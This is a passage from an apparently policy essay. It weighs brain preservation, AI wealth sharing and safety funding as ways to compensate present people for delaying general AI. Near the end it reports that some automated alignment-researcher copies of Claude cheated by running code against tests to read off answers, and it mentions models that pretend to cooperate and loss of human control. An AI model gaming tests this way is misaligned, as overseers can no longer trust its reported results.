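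The second survey asked 334 US doctors about an elderly patient whose heart stops and whom a team preserves within minutes. Scans and biopsies show that the brain is intact down to the synapses. The doctors estimated the chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality remained for revival to be technologically possible, even in the distant future. Their median estimate was 25.5 per cent, according to Particle.news' *One in Four U.S. Doctors Say Future Revival From Cryonic Brain Preservation*. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* reports that, when asked in words instead of numbers, 27.9 per cent found some form of revival plausible and 47 per cent found it implausible.

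The doctors would have to help dying patients prepare, though they may know less than the neuroscientists about how memory works. About 71 per cent of the doctors supported prescribing blood thinners to improve preservation, as Particle.news reports, and about 44 per cent favoured allowing teams to start before the heart stops. Starting early would avoid most of the damage from lost blood flow, but in most countries it would probably count as killing the patient.

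Neither survey asked how likely a preserved person is to live again. Even if the ideal case works, the team must do the procedure well, the storage must last, and somebody must later choose to pay for the revival. If the ideal case has a 40 per cent chance of working, and each of these three steps then has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of revival after a successful launch is about 20 per cent. The 80 per cent figures are only illustrations, and the one for the procedure is generous for a company that has never preserved a client.

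### How much longer would people be willing to wait?

Let s be the share of people dying before launch who live again if the launch succeeds. It equals uptake, the fraction of the dying who choose preservation, multiplied by each one's chance of revival. If half of the dying signed up and revival worked for half of those, s would be 25 per cent. The expected years of life with a launch at time t become:

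E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + [e^(−m0·t) + s·(1 − e^(−m0·t))] · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The square brackets contain everyone who can enjoy a successful launch, meaning the people still alive plus a share s of those who died waiting. If s is zero, this is the original timing formula. Preservation offers no protection against a launch that kills everyone, because the people in storage are lost as well.

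The table applies the formula to the 20 per cent case used earlier, with Bostrom's mortality rate. The last column compares a ten-year delay with launching at the preferred date when no one can be revived.

| Share revived (s) | Preferred delay | Effect of a ten-year delay on expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 years | 98 years lost |
| 1% | 0.8 years | 95 years lost |
| 10% | 1.6 years | 69 years lost |
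| 25% | 3.2 years | 26 years lost |
| 34% | 4.4 years | about even |
| 50% | 7.4 years | 46 years gained |

Preservation makes up for everything the average person loses in a ten-year delay when s is about 34 per cent. This break-even share is about 18 per cent for a five-year delay and 51 per cent for a twenty-year one. At 34 per cent, a ten-year delay would leave present people no worse off, but they would still rather launch after four or five years.

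The doctors' median of 25.5 per cent would be too low to make a ten-year delay acceptable even if every dying person signed up and nothing went wrong. The neuroscientists' 40 per cent would be enough only with about 85 per cent uptake and no failures. These conclusions assume Bostrom's high mortality rate. With Barnett's lower count of deaths, the average person gains from a ten-year delay even without preservation, and the offer of preservation matters mainly to the old.

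For someone with about ten years left to live, s would have to be about 77 per cent to make up for a ten-year delay. A patient with six months left loses little from the delay itself, because general AI will probably not arrive in time to save her even without a delay. A 20 per cent chance of waking after a launch ten years from now would be worth about 260 expected years to her. Preservation is the only concession that can offer so much to someone who will die in the first months of a delay.

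### Who could use it?

Harms estimates that almost certainly fewer than 50 people are preserved worldwide each year, out of about 62 million who die. At that rate, the chance s that a dying person is preserved and later revived is below one in a million even if revival is certain to work, and the preferred delay doesn't change.

Assisted-dying laws limit how far high-quality preservation could spread. BMJ Group notes that Oregon's law dates from 1997, while the practice is still illegal in Wisconsin and Georgia. Well under a tenth of the world's people live where assisted dying is lawful. Oregon, Vermont and Switzerland accept visitors, but a terminally ill person may be too weak or too poor to travel. Harms thinks that, leaving money aside, about three-quarters of Americans might eventually qualify if they were willing to look for a doctor who gives a pessimistic prognosis.

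People who die suddenly can't plan 15 days ahead. Patients with advanced dementia usually can't give legal consent, and by then the disease has destroyed part of what preservation is supposed to save. Some could choose to die earlier, while their memories were intact, but Oregon's six-month rule would exclude most of them.

Canada lets doctors inject the drugs used in assisted dying, which is quicker and leaves the brain short of oxygen for less time. Longtermists could campaign for similar laws elsewhere, but many people who oppose assisted dying would then oppose the whole bargain. Some disability groups fear that sick people will feel pressure to end their lives, and an offer of future revival could add to that pressure.

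Money is the next limit. Harms guesses that each preservation costs Nectome about $50,000 and that the company will set aside another $30,000 for storage. At $80,000 each, preserving everyone who dies would cost around $5 trillion a year, roughly 4 per cent of the world economy. The $200 billion a year that some writers want to spend on ageing research would preserve 2.5 million people a year, about 4 per cent of those who die.

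With a 25 per cent chance of revival, that would make s about 1 per cent and recover about three of the 98 years lost to a ten-year delay. The same sum spent on medical research would recover about 12 years, on the earlier, generous estimate. A larger industry would probably lower the price of preservation, but the price would have to fall from $80,000 to about $20,000 to match medical research.

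Malaria nets are even more cost-effective. For the price of one preservation, a charity could use them to save about 14 lives, with no need to invent a way to revive anyone. In the timing model, a person kept alive until a successful launch gains as much as a person revived after it. A donor who only wanted more people alive today to reach the launch would therefore buy nets first. But nets wouldn't help a 75-year-old in Ohio with heart failure, who may be among those with the most to lose from the delay and whose vote the bargain might need.

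### Can the storage last?

Almost everyone cryonically frozen before 1974 later thawed, often because relatives stopped paying. In the best-known case, nine bodies decayed in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, California. Today's cryonics organisations invest part of each fee and spend the returns on storage, which has worked much better so far.

The length of the wait for revival matters a great deal. If a storage organisation had a 2 per cent chance each year of failing and losing its clients, a client would have about an 82 per cent chance of still being in storage after ten years, but only a 13 per cent chance after a hundred. The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues estimated that a human brain would first be emulated around 2125, a mouse brain around 2065 and a tiny worm's around 2045. General AI might bring those dates much closer, so preservation fits a temporary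 delay better than a permanent ban.

Brain emulation is at an early stage. In 2026 Eon Systems, a company Song helped found, announced that it had connected a simulated fruit-fly brain to a simulated body. Song calls this a partial upload. The simulated neurons are very simple, and the program reads a rough direction from the simulated brain and then steers the body. Nobody has yet recovered a memory from a preserved brain, though some researchers expect to do so within five years. A success, or a careful attempt that failed, could change the minds of many neuroscientists whose estimates are now near 10 or 75 per cent. Longtermist money may therefore be better spent first on testing preservation than on subsidising it.

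Aldehyde preservation reduces the dependence on any one institution. A preserved body can last for months at room temperature while a new owner takes over, and an ordinary industrial freezer costs less to run than a supply of liquid nitrogen. But in April 2026 the non-profit that is supposed to look after Nectome's clients did not yet exist. Harms guessed that, if AI left the world much as it is, the company would have a 40 per cent chance of failing within 50 years. He thought its clients would still have a reasonable chance of being stored elsewhere, as cryonics patients were when the storage company CryoSpan closed in 2002.

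### Would it change anyone's mind about speed?

Bostrom called the social obstacles to cryonics "formidable". He pointed out that someone in storage drops out of social life for years, which makes cryonics less attractive even to people who think it would work. Other obstacles are religious objections, the cost and the embarrassment of explaining the plan to relatives. Nectome hopes that a normal funeral and a body left whole will make its procedure less awkward. One supporter thought this could make the procedure a hundred times as popular as cryonics. Another commenter doubted that it would even double the market, and noted that the need for assisted dying would create new religious objections.

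In a forum debate on pausing AI, a supporter of faster development gave two reasons why cryonics can't replace speed. He cares about nearly everyone on Earth and can't persuade them all to sign up. He also argued that curing ageing would spare people the pain and humiliation of growing old, whereas cryonics preserves them only after they have gone through it. He was happy to support cryonics alongside faster AI, but not as a substitute.

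His opponent, who favoured a pause, agreed that cryonics made little difference to the overall answer. But he added that if preservation became extremely cheap, it might save lives at about a twentieth of the current cost. Paying for it could then be better than speeding up AI, even for someone who cares mostly about present people.

Both judged preservation as a policy for the whole population, and low uptake is decisive against such a policy. As a concession, it could also matter if it reached the few people with the power to speed up AI, who could easily afford $250,000. Harms imagines that Sam Altman's child gets cancer, or that China's leader comes to believe in superintelligence shortly before learning that he is dying. A frightened person in that position might gamble with everyone's lives, and a credible chance of revival might calm him.

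As with longevity research, though, there is little evidence that fear of death drives the people building AI. One advocate of preservation accepts this but argues that offering it would still weaken a persuasive public argument for speed, that people are dying while regulators hesitate. That would work only if the public believed in revival and could afford preservation. If preservation were available only to millionaires, the offer might make people angrier about a delay.

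Preservation has the advantage of not directly making AI more powerful. Emulation is riskier because a copy of a mind might run much faster than a person and work in thousands of instances, and some AI safety researchers consider it dangerous in its own right. Longtermists could support preservation now and leave the decision about emulation until after general AI is launched.

### Would it be the same person?

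Suppose scientists cut a dead woman's preserved brain into thin slices, scan them and run the result on a computer. The resulting program has her memories and believes that it is her. On one view of personal identity she has survived, because a person stays the same person over time through the continuity of her memories and character. On another view she died, and a new being now has her memories. Defenders of the second view argue that the scientists could run the scan twice, and two beings can't both be the same woman.

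Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their heartbeat and brain activity stop, and the patients recover as themselves. This shows that a person can survive a complete pause in brain activity. It doesn't show that a person can survive as a copy, such as an uploaded mind, because the original brain restarts after surgery. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 54 per cent thought that uploading a mind amounts to death and about 27 per cent thought that the person survives.

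This doubt matters most to people who hold a person-affecting view. If the copy is someone new, reviving it benefits nobody who exists today, so on their view s is zero however well the technology works. A longtermist can still welcome the copy as one more happy life. Someone who thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving as a copy should halve her value of s. Repairing the original brain would avoid much of the problem, but after aldehyde treatment that would probably be harder than scanning it.

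Thau (2020) describes some philosophers' view that signing up for cryonics is nonetheless morally permissible and prudent for anyone who can afford it. They might say that a dying person has little to lose by trying, since the alternative is certain death. But Nectome's clients may give up their last weeks or months to die on schedule. There is also a small chance of waking in a world where the person would rather be dead, so some clients may want the instruction to cremate them.

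Even if every preserved person were revived, their families would still have to live without them in the meantime. *Grieving those frozen between life and death* (Hillenbrink, 2023) discusses Einz, a Thai girl who died of brain cancer at the age of two and whose Buddhist parents had her cryopreserved. Parents in their position may not know whether to mourn their child or wait for her. The timing model counts only the years that each person lives, so it treats ten years in storage as almost no loss. But a man whose wife dies in the first year of a ten-year delay spends the other nine without her, and he may die before she is revived.

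## What would sharing AI's wealth and benefits add?

The concessions described so far would save some of the years of life that people might lose to a delay. A share of AI's wealth would instead improve people's lives, either while they wait or after general AI arrives. The timing matters a great deal, because payments during the wait make people more patient, while a promise of wealth afterwards makes them less patient.

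### Paid now or promised for later

Longtermists could provide benefits from the first day of a delay, such as monthly cash, free clinics or cheap access to existing AI. A seamstress in Dhaka who received $50 a month through a ten-year delay would get $6,000, whatever happened to general AI afterwards. If governments and companies instead promised her a share of the wealth that general AI produces, she would get nothing until the launch, and nothing at all if she died first or the launch killed everyone.

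The promised wealth could be very large. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes an economy 50 to 75 times the size of the world economy in 2017, in which 5 per cent of output could give everyone $40,000 a year. Today, the same share would give each person only about $730 a year. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and growth this large would take two centuries at that rate. The paper cites an estimate from the economist Robin Hanson that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence. Anyone bargaining for a delay will therefore be tempted to promise wealth after launch, which looks generous and requires no payment yet.

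### Where could the money come from?

A company that signs a windfall clause agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to Bostrom. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) develops it in detail, with rates that rise in bands like income tax. In its illustration, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output, 1 per cent on profits from there up to 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on profits from there up to 10 per cent of output, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

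In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Shared among ten billion people, that comes to about $49 each.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their report, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under the clause. Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft have since passed the lowest threshold, but each would have owed less than $1 billion for 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors could legally sign the clause, partly because it costs a company almost nothing unless the company becomes richer than any in history. For the same reason, the clause would pay people alive today almost nothing during a delay.

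No leading AI company had publicly signed a windfall clause by late 2026. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave the excess to its non-profit parent, but dropped it when it restructured in 2025. The non-profit instead received about a quarter of the company's shares and pledged $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's dangers.

Public wealth funds are more popular with politicians. A government takes shares in AI companies and pays citizens a dividend from the returns. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a 50 per cent national stake in the major companies (Cameron, 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). He values the stake at $7 trillion, so paying out 4 per cent a year would give each American about $800 annually. In a poll, most Americans agreed that AI firms should hand over half their stock (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth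 fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*).

Politicians in other countries are considering similar funds. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne's *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, agreed in principle with Sanders and told two ministries to study a fund, but Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* reports that the government has not explained who would finance it or who would qualify.

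Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually feed sovereign wealth funds. An oil state collects royalties on every barrel, but an AI company may pay no dividends for years. Investors value AI companies mainly for the profits they expect later, so an agreed delay would postpone those profits and lower the value of the shares. A government that owned half of the AI industry would also lose money whenever it slowed it down. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the companies may want such a fund partly as insurance against regulation.

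Companies have also offered shares voluntarily. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published in October, commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new fund if stockholders approve. The board may add 2 per cent for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one and the board makes every addition, a tenfold increase in value would take the stake to 15 per cent. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), the company puts its total commitment at roughly 20 per cent of its shares by also counting its founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth and a scheme that matches employees' donations.

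Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares it was committing to a public benefit fund directly to the public (The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*). Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Musk said the same week that he intended to give every child in America one share in his company SpaceX. A single share would be more a symbolic gift than a source of income.

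Taxes could bring in money sooner. Dario Amodei has suggested a basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, according to Fortune (2026). His company has committed $200 million to policy research on the subject, not to payments. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed taxes on companies' AI earnings and a public wealth fund (The Decoder). It also proposed safety nets that start automatically, and Sam Altman called the plan a starting point (The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026)).

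A tax on computing power would both raise money and slow AI. Bostrom expects taxes on data centres to hold back general AI somewhat, whatever their purpose. A 10 per cent tax on the $725 billion that the four largest builders planned to spend in 2026 would have raised about $72 billion, or $9 for each person on Earth. That assumes the companies would have spent as planned, and the tax would have raised less if it had slowed the industry.

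Cheap access to existing AI may be the easiest benefit to deliver early, since it needs no new models. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians with an AI system checking their decisions made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. Patients did not report recovering significantly better, so the health benefit remains unproven. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation pledged $50 million to bring such tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028. The sum is small, but the project is further along than the national dividend schemes, none of which had paid anyone by late 2026.

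### Why promised wealth makes people impatient

In the version of Bostrom's timing model that allows for a better life after launch, each year before launch has the value q0, each year after a successful launch has the value q1, and ρ is the discount rate. The expected value of launching at time t is

E(t) = A(1 − e^(−B·t)) + C·e^(−B·t)·(1 − p0·e^(−r·t))

where B = m0 + ρ, A = q0/B and C = q1/(m1 + ρ).

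A is the value of a person's remaining life if general AI never comes. C is the value of life after a successful launch to someone who reaches it. B is the rate at which death and discounting together reduce the value of everything still to come. The highest launch risk at which present people do best to launch immediately is

p* = B(C − A)/(C(B + r))

If today's risk is higher than p*, the preferred delay is (1/r)·ln(p0/p*) years.

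Suppose the launch risk today is 50 per cent, safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, and people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. If life after launch would be twice as good as life now, the preferred delay is about 6.7 years. The table shows how the preferred delay changes with the quality of life before and after launch.

| Life before launch (q0) | Life after launch (q1) | Risk at which to launch (p*) | Preferred delay |
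|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24.7% | 6.7 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 19.9% | 8.7 years |
| 1 | 4 | 29.5% | 5.0 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | 27.1% | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 15.1% | 11.3 years |

Raising people's quality of life during the wait (q0) by 50% adds two years to the delay they prefer, while doubling their quality of life after launch (q1) shortens it by 1.7 years. People give up less by waiting if they are comfortable now, and more if they expect to be rich after launch. Only the ratio of q0 to q1 affects the date, so a package that doubled both would make people much better off without changing the delay they prefer. However good life after launch became, people in this example would still want to wait at least about 3.6 years.

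The effect depends heavily on discounting. Without discounting, the preferred delay is about 9.2 years whether life after launch is twice or four times as good as now, because centuries of extra life already outweigh everything else. But economists who advise governments normally discount, as do most people in their private decisions, so the two kinds of payment are likely to matter in practice.

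The last row of the table describes someone who expects no gain in comfort from general AI. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that advanced AI could leave many people unable to earn a living, however hard they worked or retrained. A truck driver with that fear might expect a longer life after launch but not a better one, and she would want to wait more than eleven years. If the government then guaranteed her a share that made life after launch twice as good, her preferred delay would fall to 6.7 years. Sharing wealth fairly may well be right, but longtermists should not expect it to make workers more willing to wait.

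Giving people their promised share only if launch came after an agreed date could remove most of this problem, because they would then have no financial reason to want an earlier launch. A simpler rule would increase the share with each year of waiting. Neither would work unless people trusted governments and firms to honour the terms years later.

### How much money would make up for ten years?

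In the same example, a ten-year delay is about three years longer than present people would choose, and it lowers the discounted value of their lives by about 2 per cent. Longtermists could make up for that by making life about 11 per cent better throughout the ten years, or about 2.6 per cent better after launch. Promising the 2.6 per cent improvement after launch would shorten the delay that present people prefer by only about five weeks.

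The promise looks cheap, but it pays only those who live to see a successful launch. Payments during the wait reach everyone from the start, including people who will die before it ends. They cost more because it takes a large rise in income to improve people's lives modestly. In surveys, a doubling of income typically goes with a rise of around a quarter of a point in life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The world average is between 5 and 6, so a gain of 11 per cent would be about 0.6 points, which would require a person's income to rise to about five times its current level. Life satisfaction is a rough stand-in for the model's q0, but paying this much to whole populations in rich countries is clearly unaffordable.

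The same amount of money does much more for poor people. Doubling the income of someone who lives on $3 a day costs about $1,100 a year, whereas doubling a typical American's would cost more than $40,000. Poverty, like old age, is a reason to want an early launch, so money sent to the poor would also reach many of the people whom a delay would hurt most.

Sharing wealth can also keep people alive. In an experiment in rural Kenya, a charity gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households, and infant deaths fell by nearly half. In the model, cash that prevents deaths lowers m0 as well as raising q0, and both changes lengthen the preferred delay. Paying for clinics, vaccines and old, cheap drugs does the same, so for people in poor countries, sharing wealth largely overlaps with medical help.

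### What earlier compensation schemes achieved

The United States has tried compensating people who lost their jobs because of a policy that helped the country. Trade Adjustment Assistance began in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted unions and Congress to accept lower tariffs. Workers who lost jobs to imports could apply for retraining and extra unemployment pay, and the main union federation backed the bill. The rules were so strict that officials approved no group of workers until 1969. By the early 1970s union leaders were calling the scheme "burial insurance" and had turned against free trade. Congress loosened the rules in 1974.

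Studies disagree about how much it helped. The economist Benjamin Hyman relied on the fact that some applications went by chance to more lenient officials. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than rejected ones, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more each year. A 2012 evaluation for the government compared participants with similar laid-off workers and found that participants earned less four years later. Hyman's comparison is more convincing, because people who sign up for retraining may have had worse prospects to begin with. Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022.

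Alaska's dividend has been more durable. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal share of the earnings from a fund built on oil royalties, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in the share of Alaskans with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83 per cent said no.

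Alaskans received their dividend every year without having to prove that a policy had harmed them, so nearly everyone had a reason to defend it. Laid-off workers had to apply, qualify and wait. This is a reason to accompany a delay of general AI with a flat payment to everyone from the first year, rather than a scheme that tries to identify who was harmed. But a dividend also gives people a reason to defend its source of funding. If it came from AI companies' shares, millions of voters would gain from a faster launch.

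### What can money do for someone who dies waiting?

Money could help in three ways even a woman who dies of a cancer that an earlier launch would have cured, despite the obvious objection that it is no use to the dead. The best of the three is to pay her while she is still alive.

Bostrom and colleagues defend paying people in advance for the risk of launching superintelligence. They give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk, so they argue that fairness requires that she also share in the benefits. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider paying people for a risk at the time they impose it, especially if the victims would be dead and unable to collect afterwards. The same reasoning applies equally to the risk of waiting.

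Under that principle, older and sicker people would receive more. If everyone got $100 a year for each percentage point of their yearly chance of dying, a 75-year-old in a rich country would get roughly $300 and a healthy 25-year-old less than $10. The total would still be around $620 billion a year, because the scheme amounts to paying $10,000 for each of the roughly 62 million deaths a year. Advance payments of this size would acknowledge the loss but not fully compensate for it.

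Money can also go to her family. People buy life insurance because they care what happens to their children after they die, so a guaranteed payment to her children would be worth something to her while she was alive. The United States already compensates people harmed by one public health policy, vaccination. A small tax on each dose pays for a fund that gives up to $250,000 to the family of anyone killed by a vaccine. Because proving the cause in each case would be too hard, officials presume that vaccines caused certain listed injuries. A delay fund would be harder to run, because nobody could tell which patients an earlier launch would have saved.

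Finally, money can pay for her care. The World Health Organization estimates that only about 14 per cent of the people who need palliative care, which relieves pain and distress in serious illness, receive it. In 2017 a commission set up by *The Lancet* calculated that supplying the missing morphine would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest available prices. Nurses, training and changes to drug laws would cost more. Even so, few other concessions would do as much for people who are certain to die during a delay, and this one would be worth paying for even without a delay.

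How far these measures satisfy the dying depends on what they expect from general AI. On Bostrom's figures, a man with about ten years to live loses more than 600 expected years to a ten-year delay when the launch risk starts at 20 per cent. If he believes those figures, a pension will not persuade him to accept the delay. Another man of the same age may doubt that AI will ever cure ageing and want it mainly because it might make his family richer. A payment now and a promise to his grandchildren could give him most of what he hoped for.

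## Which safety investments cost present people no time?

Medicine and money compensate present people for a delay. Extra safety work lowers the chance that the launch kills them, which benefits both them and longtermists. If the work doesn't delay the launch, both groups would want to fund it, and present people would give up only what else the money could have bought.

Four kinds of safety work are the usual candidates. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model, which might expose one that only pretends to cooperate. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Security staff try to stop spies and criminals from copying a model, since thieves could run it without safeguards. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, listed 38 ways to steal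 a model and judged that companies could not yet withstand the best efforts of the most capable states.

More money would pay for more staff in all four fields. Alignment and interpretability also need a great deal of computing power, since researchers have to repeat on large models what worked on small ones.

### How faster safety work changes the wait

In the timing model, better-funded safety work raises g, the fraction of the remaining launch risk removed each year. The table shows the effect of doubling g from 10 to 20 per cent, using Bostrom's mortality rate and a launch risk that starts at 50 per cent. The last two rows cover the case where longtermists want to wait until the risk has fallen to 5 per cent.

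| | 10% of risk removed a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present people's preferred delay | 9.4 years | 7.3 years |
| Launch risk at that date | 19% | 10% |
| Expected life with that delay | 910 years | 1,059 years |
| Delay needed to reach a 5% risk | 21.9 years | 10.3 years |
| Expected life lost by waiting that long | 123 years | 22 years |

Present people would choose to launch two years sooner, at about half the risk. The gap between their preferred date and the one longtermists want would shrink from more than twelve years to three, so the other concessions would have to make up for much less.

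Faster safety work can push the preferred launch date back, because Bostrom found that very slow progress also favours an early launch. When the launch risk starts at 20 per cent, raising the rate of safety progress (g) from 5 to 20 per cent moves the preferred date from today to 3.2 years away, by which time the risk has fallen to just under 10 per cent. Funding work that succeeds can therefore give present people a reason to wait. Bostrom notes one exception to launching early when progress is very slow. If the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, present people would do best never to launch.

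Suppose a breakthrough halves the starting risk from 50 to 25 per cent but doesn't speed up later safety work, which still removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The delay that present people prefer falls from 9.4 years to 2.8, and the risk at launch is 19 per cent either way. Present people would use the whole improvement to launch sooner, so longtermists who pay for such a breakthrough might want an agreement on the launch date first.

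### How much is safety worth to present people?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much people should spend on safety if they give no weight to future generations. He took the arrival of powerful AI as given, so his model concerns spending that causes no delay.

One person in the model stands for everybody. For about ten years, this person divides each year's income between consumption and safety. Then the danger either kills everyone or passes for good. If x is the amount spent on safety, the risk is

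(1 − φ)·δ0 + φ·δ0·e^(−α·x)

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. The best amount to spend is the one at which the extra chance of survival from one more dollar is worth as much as the consumption given up.

American regulators value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average output per person of around $85,000. In his main case, Jones assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction. He assumed that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concluded that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety every year for a decade. When he changed one assumption at a time, the answer ranged from 5.9 to 23.2 per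 cent.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal safety spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When he gave some weight to future people, counting only as many of them as are alive today, optimal spending in the main case rose to 29.5 per cent.

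Those figures need a correction. In the main case, spending a full year's GDP lowers each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs $85,000. Jones gets a high figure in the March 2025 version of the paper because he compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect on the best level of spending as dividing the risk by ten. For a 1 per cent risk, the best spending falls from Jones's 15.8 per cent of GDP to zero, and 15.8 per cent becomes the best spending for a 10 per cent risk. A 5 per cent risk, close to the median forecast of AI researchers, would justify about 8.3 per cent. With his other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 per cent. The simulations overstate the case for spending in the same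 way, since they assumed risks of 2 per cent or less.

Jones leaves out most of the benefits a successful launch might bring, and including them would push the figures back up. For someone with 40 years left to live, one percentage point of safety is worth about five months of expected life. If survivors could expect to live 1,400 years, it would be worth 14 years.

### How much do people spend now?

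In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, while estimates from 2024 and 2025 put outside funding for AI safety research at roughly $100 million to $200 million a year. One count found about 1,100 people working full time in the field.

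AI companies also do safety research, but they rarely publish what it costs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), cites an Anthropic figure that safety took about 6 per cent of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026. A group of prominent AI scientists has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Even if the companies together spent $5 billion a year on safety, the total would be less than 2 per cent of $310 billion.

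Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter for the book *Essays on Longtermism*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending against catastrophes. They say a democratic government can't base its policy on longtermism, because longtermism would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. On their view, longtermists should campaign for the spending that cost-benefit analysis supports. Nobody would need to compensate present people for that increase.

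### How much safety does money buy?

Jones had to guess how well money reduces the risk, because nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) centres on this unknown. Gan modelled an AI company over the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The catastrophe in his model is a permanent loss of human control, with a probability of 75 per cent if there is no slowdown. He took that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

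Gan then chose the effectiveness of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut the 75 per cent to 40. On that assumption, a month of safety research at its usual scale removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, and a year removes about 64 per cent, much more than the 10 or 20 per cent a year in the table above. He stresses that such numbers are judgements, not estimates.

His model also includes diminishing returns. Half of safety progress needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns from running its models. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power given to safety. Doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 per cent of the company's total therefore speeds up progress by only about a fifth. By the same formula, removing 20 per cent of the risk a year instead of 10 would take about ten times as much computing power, or roughly half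 the company's total.

One policy he tested, which he calls a safety floor, comes close to the offer considered here. The company moves computing power from its customers to safety research and develops AI at the usual speed. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by 29 percentage points, from 75 to about 46 per cent. Under ten different assumptions about how safety research might work, the reduction ranged from 7 to 44 points.

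A safety floor also leaves the risk unchanged if the research turns out to be useless, though customers lose some service. A policy that slows development can raise the risk in that case, because each dangerous model is in use for longer. One such policy raised it by about five points when Gan assumed that safety research achieved nothing.

Delaying by a year would reduce the risk much more. In another of his policies, the company spends twelve months on safety research alone and then develops AI on its original schedule, a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The risk falls to 2 per cent if safety research is as effective as he assumed. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which is a serious drawback.

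Gan also asked when a regulator could promise to keep the danger below about 5 per cent a month. To meet that limit, safety research would have to cut the most advanced model's initial danger about 57-fold. In his scenario, that is impossible without a delay. Even if the company cut off every customer and gave half its computing power to safety for all 18 months, the danger would fall only about 25-fold.

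Safety funding might achieve more if AI could do the research. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment with what it called automated alignment researchers, nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that could run experiments and share results. They worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, without reducing the strong model to the weaker one's level. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability in a week. The nine copies closed 97 per cent of the gap in five more days, for about $18,000.

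This shows that money can buy very fast progress on a problem with a clear score, but most alignment problems don't have one. The experiment used small models, and the best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Some copies looked for ways to cheat, such as running code against tests to read off the right answer, so people still had to check their work. If checking becomes the bottleneck, buying more copies will help less and less.

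### Does "no delay" hold up?

The first difficulty is that a company has limited computing power at any time. In the paper on allocation, Gan compares taking computing power for safety work from customers with taking it from the research that makes AI more capable. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any stage of AI development. If customers gave up the equivalent of about two months of services, mostly early in the 18 months, the risk would fall from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent if it started lower.

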